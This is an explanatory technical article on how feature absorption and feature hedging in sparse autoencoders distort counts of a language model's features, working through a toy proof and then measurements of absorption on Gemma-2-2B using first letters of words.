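# Feature absorption and feature hedging: how they distort feature counts in sparse autoencoders

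## What a sparse autoencoder's feature count measures

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part corresponds to one hidden unit of the autoencoder. The number of units is an unreliable count of the things the language model represents, even though many units respond to recognisable things, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Feature absorption and feature hedging, two systematic errors in what autoencoders learn, both make the two numbers differ.

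### Features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue.

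The usual remedy is to look for directions in place of single neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation is then a weighted sum,

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. For the token "short", the sum might contain one direction for beginning with the letter S and another for the word itself, with a weight of zero on nearly everything else. A feature, in this sense, is a property that the network itself represents as a direction. Elhage and colleagues weigh three working definitions of the word and commit firmly to none of them, and the claim that features are directions remains a hypothesis, though one with a good deal of evidence behind it.

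A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, so its size does not set an upper limit on the feature count. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network that uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions is said to use superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy model that had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, the model stored more of them along overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction picks up a little of its neighbours, but the interference stays low because sparse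 features seldom occur together.

### The autoencoder and its loss

An autoencoder tries to recover the sum from the activation alone. In the standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list $z$ of non-negative numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

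$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent, which has an encoder direction (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and a decoder direction (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The two directions can differ. A latent fires when the activation points far enough along its encoder direction, since the ReLU sets negative values to zero. It then adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly it fires. The set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

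Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all latent activations times a coefficient $\lambda$. It pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from few latents. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, which needs no penalty because it keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. With either method, L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. A dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59 uses fewer than 0.4% of them on a typical token.

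This loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents. It has no term for whether latents match features, so any match is a by-product of training. The field's terminology obscures this, because Bricken and colleagues, like many others, call the hidden units themselves "features". An engineer sets the number of latents by choosing the autoencoder's width, whereas the number of features depends on the language model.

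### Checking a latent against a feature

Deciding whether a latent stands for a feature requires checking when it fires. Precision is the share of its firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which it fires. One latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary of Bricken and colleagues responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Its precision is therefore 0.81, rising to 0.98 for strong activations. Its recall is imperfect. In a random sample of text, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places. Someone who looked only at the latent's strongest activations would see only Arabic and have no reason to suspect these misses.

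Measuring recall requires independent knowledge of where the feature occurs. For Arabic, character codes provide this. For most properties, researchers fit a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to predict the property from the model's activations. For "starts with S", they label tokens by first letter and fit a logistic regression to the activations. If the probe picks out the S-words and the latent does not, the activations contained the information and the dictionary failed to isolate it. If the probe fails too, the model may represent the property poorly or not at all. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from a chess-playing model. On 6 of 15 strategy concepts, probes scored below 0.95 in F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), and the dictionaries did worst on those same concepts. A successful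 probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it in its computation.

Many features occur only when a more general feature is also present. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) would call "starts with S" the parent feature and "short" the child. Absorption arises from such pairs, which are common in language.

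### From latents to an inventory

If latents and features matched one to one, and each latent fired exactly when its feature was present, the list of latents would be a complete list of the model's features, and its length would be the number of features. People want such a list because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, it would let an analyst make claims about all of a model's features at once, for instance that no feature connected with deception takes part in a given computation. Whether a complete list is possible is in dispute. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces this plan to a strong hypothesis about features and argues that the hypothesis is probably false, though weaker versions probably hold.

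Nobody knows in advance how wide a dictionary should be, so one approach is to train wider and wider dictionaries and see whether the feature count levels off, which would suggest that nearly all the features had been found. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the risk that the count will keep growing to the problem of measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets finer. It tested this on networks of 64 hidden neurons that had learned three small parity tasks (deciding whether a group of four bits holds an odd or even number of ones), so that the task itself limited how many meaningful features there could be. Dictionary widths ran from half the size of the hidden layer to 16 times its size. With a sparsity coefficient of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off, though at 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. At 0.01, the count kept growing across every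 width. Because a plateau depends on a setting that the experimenter chooses, the paper treats comparisons between networks under identical settings as more reliable than any absolute count.

According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a wide enough dictionary can minimise the loss by giving each datapoint its own latent. Datapoints on the same ray from the dictionary's bias can share a latent, and a larger penalty leaves more points near the bias without one, so the width at which this becomes possible depends on the penalty and on how many rays the data occupy. The number of rays is a poor proxy for the number of features, since two features of fixed strength that sometimes occur alone and sometimes together produce three rays. A dictionary of 16 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens is far from this limit, but the limit's existence means that a falling loss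 is not evidence that the dictionary has found more features. Gao and colleagues note the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input, which would reconstruct everything perfectly but have no structure worth studying.

At practical widths, latents can also fail to correspond to distinct features for simpler reasons, because some are dead and others are duplicates. Dead latents never fire on any input in a large sample, for which Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die, and they cite an earlier dictionary of 34 million latents of which only 12 million were live. Their countermeasures reduced the dead share to 7% in their 16-million-latent dictionary. Counting only live latents excludes the dead ones but still includes duplicates. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another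 one-layer model, found no dead latents, but more than half of the live ones fired on fewer than one token in 10,000 and had almost the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of these rare latents fired together.

Other features have no latent. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people so obscure that they must come up less than once in a million tokens, and a dictionary gains little from using a latent for one of them. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest dictionary, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The reconstructions evidently left out a good part of what the model uses, although Gao and colleagues say some of the reconstruction error may come from unstructured noise rather than features.

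### Feature splitting

Feature splitting is the replacement of one latent in a narrow dictionary by several more specific latents in a wider one. Bricken and colleagues described it in 2023, after training dictionaries of different widths on the same one-layer model. At a width of 512, one latent covered base64, a format that writes binary data as ordinary letters and digits. At 4,096, there were three base64 latents. One responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that decodes into readable text. At 16,384, there were many more.

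Feature splitting doesn't necessarily make a dictionary harder to interpret. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens that begin with a capital L and with a lowercase l, and a reader who wants "starts with L" can use both. But to count the model's features, someone has to decide whether the two latents represent one feature or two.

Bricken and colleagues proposed a picture in which there is a correct number of features. Dictionary learning with unlimited width would return some idealised set of features, and a narrower dictionary returns a coarser summary of that set, so feature splitting brings the list closer to the truth. But they also wrote that if some features are really continuous families, finding the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed problem.

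The wider dictionaries trained by Bricken and colleagues also contained hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. The model may have a separate feature for each pairing of word and subject. Or it may have one feature for "the" and one for each subject, which it adds together, and the sparsity penalty leads the autoencoder to use a single latent for each combination. In that case, 100 common words and 50 subjects would make 150 features, but the autoencoder could represent them with 5,000 latents. Bricken and colleagues thought the separate features were probably real to some extent, because a model can predict the next word after "the" in a physics text more precisely with a dedicated feature than by adding two general ones. This is a reason separate features would be useful to the model, but it doesn't establish how many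 of them are real.

### Absorption and hedging

In absorption, a parent feature's latent fails to fire where a child feature's latent fires, because the child's latent also adds the parent's direction to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short", where a latent for that word supplies the "starts with S" direction instead. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty because one latent fires instead of two.

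Hedging occurs when a dictionary has too few latents. A latent that mainly tracks one feature then mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes this mixing to the reconstruction error, which can be lower when a latent blends two features than when it copies one exactly.

The definitions of absorption and hedging both assume a list of true features. Suppose a model has a parent direction $p$ and a child direction $c$, and the child never occurs without the parent, so the only activations are $p$ and $p + c$. A dictionary has one latent that writes $p$ and another that writes $p + c$, and the two never fire together. This is absorption if the true features are "parent" and "child", but the dictionary is perfect if they are "parent alone" and "parent with child", because each feature then has its own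 latent that fires exactly when it should. We can't tell from the activations which list is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the related point that when two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

There is some evidence that a list of features exists. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on two models that differed only in their random starting point. For a typical latent in one dictionary, the closest match in the other had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. The latents therefore reflect more than the quirks of a single model, though part of the agreement may come from the two models having learned from the same text.

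In synthetic experiments, researchers can list the true features because they choose them. Chanin and colleagues, for example, built artificial activations from four directions, which meant that any departure from those four was an error. No one has such a list for a language model, so the same researchers tested a property they could label, the first letter of a token, and used a probe to confirm that the model's activations encode it. Their result covers 26 letters and none of the model's other features, whose number is unknown.

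## How absorption arises from the sparsity penalty

Chanin and colleagues show with a short calculation that absorption follows from the autoencoder's loss. They use the smallest case, a model with one parent feature and one child feature, and a dictionary with one latent for each. They compare two such dictionaries, one whose latents match the features and one in which the child's latent has absorbed the parent's direction. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the absorbing dictionary has a smaller sparsity penalty.

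### The proof for one parent and one child

Chanin and colleagues write $f_1$ for the parent's direction and $f_2$ for the child's. The two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. Because the child never occurs without the parent, an activation has only three possible values. It is $f_1$ when the parent occurs alone (probability $p_{10}$), $f_1 + f_2$ when both occur (probability $p_{11}$), and zero when neither occurs.

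The proof uses a family of dictionaries that depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$, the dictionary matches the features. As $\delta$ rises, the parent latent responds less when the child feature is present, and the child latent adds more of the parent's direction to the reconstruction, until absorption is complete at $\delta = 1$.

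When the parent occurs alone, the input's dot product with the encoder direction is 1 for the parent latent and 0 for the child latent, so the reconstruction is $f_1$. When both features occur, the parent latent's activation is

$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta ,$$

and the child latent's activation is 1. The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2 .$$

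This is exact for every value of $\delta$, because the child latent adds whatever part of the parent's direction the parent latent no longer contributes.

The sparsity penalty does depend on $\delta$. The activations sum to 1 when the parent occurs alone and to $2 - \delta$ when both features occur, so the average sum is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10} .$$

The sparsity penalty falls at the rate $p_{11}$ as $\delta$ rises. The reconstruction error stays at zero, so the total loss also falls and is lowest at $\delta = 1$.

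In their toy experiments, Chanin and colleagues use a parent feature that occurs on 25% of inputs and a child feature that occurs on 5%. This gives $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The average sum of activations is $0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 = 0.30$ for the dictionary that matches the features and $0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25$ for the absorbing one. In the absorbing dictionary, the parent latent fires on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, so its recall is 80%. Its precision is still 100% because it never fires without the parent.

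The parent latent's recall drops only when $\delta$ reaches 1. At $\delta = 0.9$, the latent still fires whenever the child is present, with an activation of 0.1. The loss is lowest at $\delta = 1$ for any positive sparsity coefficient $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ only scales the reduction in the penalty. A weaker penalty would therefore not prevent absorption in a strict hierarchy.

### Decoder directions of fixed length

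The proof lets the child latent's decoder direction grow from length 1 to $\sqrt{2}$, which makes the saving in the sparsity penalty look larger than it would be in most autoencoders. If decoder directions could have any length, training could double a direction's length and halve the latent's activation, which would cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Dorrell (2026) explains in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the standard remedy is to hold every decoder direction to length 1.

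Under that rule, the child latent needs an activation of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to write the same vector, and the average sum of activations becomes

$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10} .$$

This still decreases over the whole range from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$. With the toy rates, it falls from 0.30 to about 0.27, so the absorbing dictionary achieves roughly 59% of the reduction in the original proof.

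The saving has a geometric explanation. When decoder directions have length 1, the sum of activations is the length of a path from zero to the reconstruction, with one step along each active latent's direction. With separate latents for parent and child, the path has a step of length 1 along $f_1$ and another along $f_2$, for a total of 2. With an absorbing latent, the path is the diagonal, which has length 1.41. The proof assumes that the two directions are at right angles and the features are equally strong, but the diagonal is shorter at any angle and for any strengths, unless the directions coincide.

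The same shortcut exists for features that are not in a hierarchy. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a single latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Because red things and triangles also occur separately, a dictionary that reconstructs everything still needs the two separate latents, so the combined latent is an extra one. In a hierarchy, the child never occurs without its parent, so the child's latent can write the sum of both directions every time it fires. This reduces the number of active latents without adding one to the dictionary.

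### Recall when a parent has many children

Most parents have many children. "Starts with S" has a child for every word that begins with S, and these children are mutually exclusive, since a token can be only one word. The calculation extends to this case directly. Suppose the parent occurs with probability $P$, and the children that have latents of their own occur with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_m$. The absorbing dictionary subtracts every one of these children's directions from the parent latent's encoder and adds the parent's direction to every one of their decoders. No input contains more than one child, so the savings add up, and the parent latent fires only where none of these children is present:

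$$\text{recall} = 1 - \frac{q_1 + \dots + q_m}{P} .$$

The parent latent's recall is one minus the fraction of the parent feature's occurrences that child latents absorb. In the toy example, this is $1 - 0.05/0.25 = 0.8$. A second child feature with the same frequency and its own latent would lower recall to 0.6.

The parent latent fires as it should on a child feature that has no latent of its own, so the rule predicts more absorption in wider dictionaries. A narrow dictionary has latents for only a few common words. A wider one adds latents for rarer words, which describes those words better but stops the parent latent from firing on them. For example, if 1,000 words start with S and each word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, which is roughly how word frequencies behave, the "starts with S" latent would have a recall of 87% when only the most common word has its own latent.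 Recall would fall to 61% with latents for the ten most common words, and to 31% with latents for the hundred most common.

If the child features with their own latents covered every occurrence of the parent feature, the parent latent would never fire and its recall would be zero. Only the specific latents would remain, which is feature splitting. When coverage is partial, the parent latent still fires on the occurrences that the child latents don't cover, and a count of live latents includes it as if it represented the whole parent feature.

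The rule assumes that every child with a latent absorbs the parent completely, so it gives the lowest recall that this mechanism can produce. A trained dictionary's recall may be higher. The rule also assumes that the children are mutually exclusive. "Mammal" and "pet" are both children of "animal", but a dog is both. If each of their latents added the whole "animal" direction, the reconstruction of a dog would contain that direction twice. Absorption by overlapping children therefore increases reconstruction error, and the simple sum no longer applies.

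### Absorption in toy experiments

A dictionary with a lower loss exists, but training might not find it. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does by training autoencoders on artificial activations. They placed four features at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space and gave each autoencoder four latents. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, all with strength 1. They set the sparsity coefficient to only 0.00003 and trained on 100 million activations.

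When the four features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them, with one latent per feature and matching encoder and decoder directions. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only when the common feature was present, while keeping its frequency at 5% of inputs. The trained autoencoder matched the proof's pattern at $\delta = 1$. The parent latent had the correct decoder direction but fired only when the child was absent, and the child latent fired correctly but its decoder included both features' directions. The latents for the two independent features were unaffected.

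Neither a shortage of latents nor superposition explains the absorption in this experiment, because the dictionary had as many latents as there were features and the features were orthogonal. Shi and colleagues make the same point about the proof, in which a hierarchy and a sparsity penalty are enough to cause absorption. The experiment also shows that a correct count does not mean the latents match the features. There were four features and all four latents were live, but two of the latents did not match any feature.

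Absorption makes a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ. In the proof's dictionary at $\delta = 1$, the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.71 for both the parent and the child latent, compared with 1 before absorption. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch could help detect absorption, though they note that it may have other causes. An autoencoder with tied weights cannot have this mismatch because it uses the same directions for encoding and decoding.

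### Partial absorption

Features in a language model are unlikely to have the same strength every time they occur. Chanin and colleagues therefore let the parent's strength vary, with a variance of 0.1, and kept the child's at 1. They found what they call partial absorption, in which the parent latent sometimes fires weakly and sometimes not at all when the child is present. They report these sample activations:

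| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The numbers fit the proof's family with $\delta \approx 0.78$. The child latent writes the parent's and child's directions in a fixed proportion, so its output cannot track changes in the parent's strength. Here it writes about 0.78 of the parent's direction whenever it fires. If the parent's strength is 1.00, the parent latent adds the missing 0.22, and if it is 0.90, the parent latent adds 0.12. At 0.75, the child latent writes slightly too much of the parent's direction, so the parent latent does not fire. The child latent's activation of 1.27 also fits this $\delta$, because a decoder direction of length 1 requires an activation of $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} \approx 1.27$.

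Partial absorption still reduces the penalty. When both features have strength 1, the activations sum to 1.49, compared with 2 for separate latents. Partial absorption also makes recall depend on the threshold for counting a latent as firing. If any positive activation counts, the parent latent has no misses at strengths of 0.90 and 1.00, even though it has lost most of its activation there.

Chanin and colleagues also found the pattern of absorption in both the encoder and the decoder when the hierarchy had exceptions, though absorption was weaker than in the strict hierarchy. In this experiment, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The parent latent had an activation of 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and 0.67 when the child was also present.

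The proof's family of dictionaries shows why exceptions matter. When the child occurs alone, its latent still writes $\delta$ of the parent's direction, and this adds a squared error of $\delta^2$. If the child occurs alone with probability $p_{01}$, moving from no absorption to a given $\delta$ changes the loss by

$$-\lambda\, p_{11}\,\delta + p_{01}\,\delta^2 .$$

Within this family, the loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda p_{11} / (2 p_{01})$, or at 1 if that value exceeds 1. Absorption becomes stronger as the sparsity coefficient rises and weaker as the child occurs alone more often. A smaller coefficient should therefore reduce absorption in loose hierarchies, but not in strict ones such as that between a word and its first letter.

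The incentive for absorption remains even without a penalty term in the loss. Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK autoencoder, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch, so that an average of $k$ fire per input. This experiment used 12 features at right angles to each other. Ten occurred independently with probability 0.15. The other two were a parent, which occurred with probability 0.4, and a child, which was present 60% of the time the parent was. The autoencoder again showed a clear absorption pattern.

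The text gives $k = 2$ for this experiment. A figure caption gives 12, which is probably an error, since it would impose no limit if the dictionary had one latent per feature. An input contains $10 \times 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14$ features on average, so a dictionary that matched the features would need more active latents on average than the limit allows. With absorption, one fewer latent fires whenever the child is present, which lowers the average to 1.90. Under a fixed limit, absorption improves reconstruction because another latent can fire in place of the one that is no longer needed.

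### What the proof leaves open

Shi and colleagues restate the proof in their survey and list its limits. The proof covers one family of dictionaries and assumes that features are orthogonal and have fixed strength, that decoder directions can have any length, and that there are no biases. It shows that absorption lowers the loss within this family, but not that the best possible dictionary absorbs features, because a dictionary outside the family might have an even lower loss.

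A short argument closes most of this gap for an isolated parent and child. If decoder directions have length 1, the latent activations on an input must sum to at least the length of the reconstruction, by the triangle inequality. The absorbing dictionary reaches this minimum on every input, with a sum of 1 when the parent occurs alone and $\sqrt{2}$ when both features occur. Without a bias, no dictionary of any width can reconstruct these activation vectors exactly at a lower penalty. Allowing some reconstruction error doesn't give another dictionary an advantage, because the absorbing latents point directly along the two activation vectors and can balance error against penalty at least as well.

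Dorrell shows that when the penalty is small, the best bias is the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. In the toy example, 75% of inputs contain neither the parent nor the child, so the geometric median of the pair's activations is zero and the bias changes nothing.

This argument doesn't extend to a real dictionary, which is far too narrow to have a separate latent for every combination of features. Neither the proof nor the geometric argument shows which compromise is best at a given width.

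*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with four dog breeds, in which one latent responds only to Border Collies and another responds to the other three breeds. The paper proves that feature hierarchies give rise to patterns like this one and that these patterns are partial minima of the loss, where adjusting one part of the autoencoder while the rest stays fixed does not reduce the loss. It offers this as the reason absorption persists even with careful training.

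A partial minimum need not be the lowest point, so this theorem alone does not rule out avoiding absorption through better optimisation. But in the calculation for an isolated parent and child, the absorbing dictionary is the optimum, so better optimisation would only bring training closer to it. Preventing absorption in that case requires changing the objective or the form of the autoencoder.

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive a threshold for a different event that they also call feature absorption. In their model, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a component of its own with size $\alpha$, $k$ children are active at once, and each active latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$. A dictionary with a latent for each child reconstructs the input exactly and has a loss of $\lambda k$, while a dictionary with only a parent latent has a penalty of $\lambda$ plus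 a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent-only dictionary has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. The children then collapse into the shared parent direction, whereas in the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe, the children keep their latents and the parent latent stops firing. With only one active child, as when a token is a single word, the collapse never lowers the loss. Zhang and colleagues treat the two events as separate and say that their theorem predicts only their own. They also argue that hedging does not explain their results in Pythia-160m, a small language model, because the encoder and decoder directions of the latents they checked had a median cosine similarity of 0.94. This does not exclude hedging, which affects both directions alike. If a latent's decoder direction blends two features, the activation that minimizes reconstruction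 error is the input's projection onto that blend, so the best encoder direction matches the decoder.

### Whether absorption is an error

Most of this literature treats absorption as a defect. *Tree SAE* describes it as "blind spots" in a general latent, as when a latent for female names does not fire on "Lily" once another latent specialises in that name. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls it unwanted. Dorrell, however, argues that absorption is a property of a correctly optimised dictionary, because a dictionary that copied the hierarchy would not be stable.

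The argument uses a condition that every local optimum must satisfy. For two latents, A and B, it works as follows. Take only the inputs on which A is off, and express B's activation on each of them relative to B's average, on a scale where being off counts as −1. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions must then lie within the range of these values. (With more latents, the range becomes a convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points.)

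Suppose that A fires on every dog and B on every labrador. Whenever A is off, the input contains no dog and therefore no labrador, so B is off too, and the only value in the range is −1. The cosine similarity would have to be exactly 1, making the two decoder directions identical. A dictionary with separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" that fire whenever they should is therefore never an optimum, whatever the angle between the directions. The proof by Chanin and colleagues improves such a dictionary by shifting some activation from the "dog" latent to the "labrador" latent, which is always possible because the "dog" latent is active on every labrador.

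After absorption, A fires only on dogs that are not labradors. B is now sometimes on when A is off, which widens the range to between −1 and 19 at the toy rates. The cosine similarity between the two decoder directions is 0.71, and −0.71 lies inside this range. The condition also holds with A and B exchanged. In Dorrell's account, absorption turns a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, which this kind of dictionary represents stably. Feature splitting does the same, and absorption differs only in that one category is a remainder, such as "dogs of no breed that has its own latent".

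Dorrell checked the condition on an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model. On the kind of web text used in training, none of the about 14 million pairs formed by 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it. Violations appeared when the same autoencoder processed French or German Wikipedia or computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. For example, a latent that responded to French loan words in English text fired very widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a latent for a grammatical word fired. The test could therefore detect hierarchies among latents, but it detected none on familiar text. It covered only pairs and samples of up to 100 latents from one dictionary, and the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum.

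These results make it hard to see absorption as a failure of training. They do not show that the language model itself uses the remainder categories, nor does Dorrell claim that it does. Dorrell attributes splitting and absorption to the method and says that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies. Dorrell thus agrees with Chanin and colleagues on the mechanism. Whether absorption is an error depends on the standard, because an optimum of the loss can still describe the model incorrectly.

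Chanin and colleagues judge a latent by whether it behaves as it appears to on inspection. An absorbed parent latent does not, and its strongest examples, like those of the Arabic-script latent, don't show the inputs it misses. The child latent's examples show only the word "short", although its decoder also adds the first-letter direction. The researchers are most concerned about uses that require finding every instance of a behaviour, such as detecting bias or deception. They also warn that explaining a model's behaviour may take many more latents than expected.

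Interventions have the same problem. In the toy dictionary, setting the parent latent to zero removes the parent's direction from only 80% of its occurrences. Setting the child latent to zero removes the parent's direction along with the child's.

Absorption need not lose information about the parent. In the proof's dictionary at $\delta = 1$, adding the two activations together gives the parent's strength on every input. But this requires knowing which latents have absorbed the parent. For "starts with S", there could be hundreds, and finding them takes labelled examples of the property that the dictionary was meant to find without labels. An accurate description of the parent latent would also have to list every exception, and the list would grow with each new child latent.

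In an inventory of features, then, absorption is an error whenever the parent is one of the model's own features, but we cannot tell from activations alone whether it is. Shi and colleagues say that calling latents that merge several features errors requires first stating which features the autoencoder should recover, and the same is true of absorption. For the first letter of a word, a linear probe can supply that target.

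## Measuring absorption in language models as dictionaries widen

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a Google DeepMind language model with about two billion parameters, using the first letters of words. Their dictionaries came mainly from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders trained on the same model. They tested all of its residual stream dictionaries that have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The residual stream is the vector that each layer of the model reads and updates. Every dictionary in which they could measure absorption showed some, and the wider dictionaries showed more.

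### The first-letter task

The task is to name the first letter of a word that is a single token. The prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Gemma-2-2B does this well for tokens of any length, but it gets worse at spelling whole words as they get longer.

The researchers recorded the model's activation at the word itself ("dog" in this example). They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the words and kept the other 20% for testing. For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Usually one latent, or at most a few, stood out. A different selection method gave nearly identical results.

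None of the dictionaries matched the probes' F1 scores. At low L0, the first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall, and at high L0 the reverse was true. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 differed between letters. Absorption would lower recall, but so would an activation threshold that is too high. To distinguish these causes, the researchers examined the words a latent misses.

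### Two latents and the word "short"

The main example is a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. This is latent 6510 in a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, and it has an F1 of 0.81. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

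The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so the two contribute similar amounts of the "starts with S" direction. A similarity of 0.12 is also well above chance, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02.

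To find out whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers ran an ablation, which means setting a latent to zero and measuring the change in the model's output. Their measure was the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25:

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l ,$$

where $g_l$ is the logit of letter $l$, the raw score that the model turns into a probability, and $y$ is the correct letter. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in, so that removing the latent was the only change. Without latent 1085, $m$ fell by more than 6. No other latent had an effect anywhere near 0.5.

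They then removed the probe's direction from latent 1085's decoder and repeated the ablation, and the effect disappeared. A cosine similarity of 0.12 means the probe's direction makes up only about 1.4% of the decoder direction's squared length. The other 98.6%, which presumably describes the word "short" in other ways, had no significant effect on the answer. This is good evidence that latent 1085 supplies the first letter, but only for one word.

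### Telling splitting from absorption

To measure how common absorption is, the researchers first had to distinguish it from feature splitting. In a layer 0 dictionary with an L0 of 105, for example, latent 7112 represents lowercase l and latent 7657 represents capital L. Each misses the other's tokens because of splitting rather than absorption.

The researchers identified such splits with a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that can use only $k$ latents. They trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty that favours small weights, kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trained a new probe on only those. For the letter L, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For the letter N, every latent after the first added less than 0.01. They counted a latent as part of a split if adding it raised F1 by more than 0.03, and report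 that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well.

The test works because a split latent covers a large share of a letter's words, while a latent like 1085 covers only one word and barely changes F1. A latent for a common prefix could fall between the two. If it covered enough words to pass the threshold, the test would count it as part of a split, even if the general latent looked complete except for an unexplained gap at that prefix. The distinction between splitting and absorption is therefore partly a matter of degree.

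### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues calculate the absorption rate for each letter in four steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents with the k-sparse probe, including any that result from splitting.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate the ablation effect of each latent on these words, using integrated gradients, a faster approximation to removing latents one at a time.
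4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

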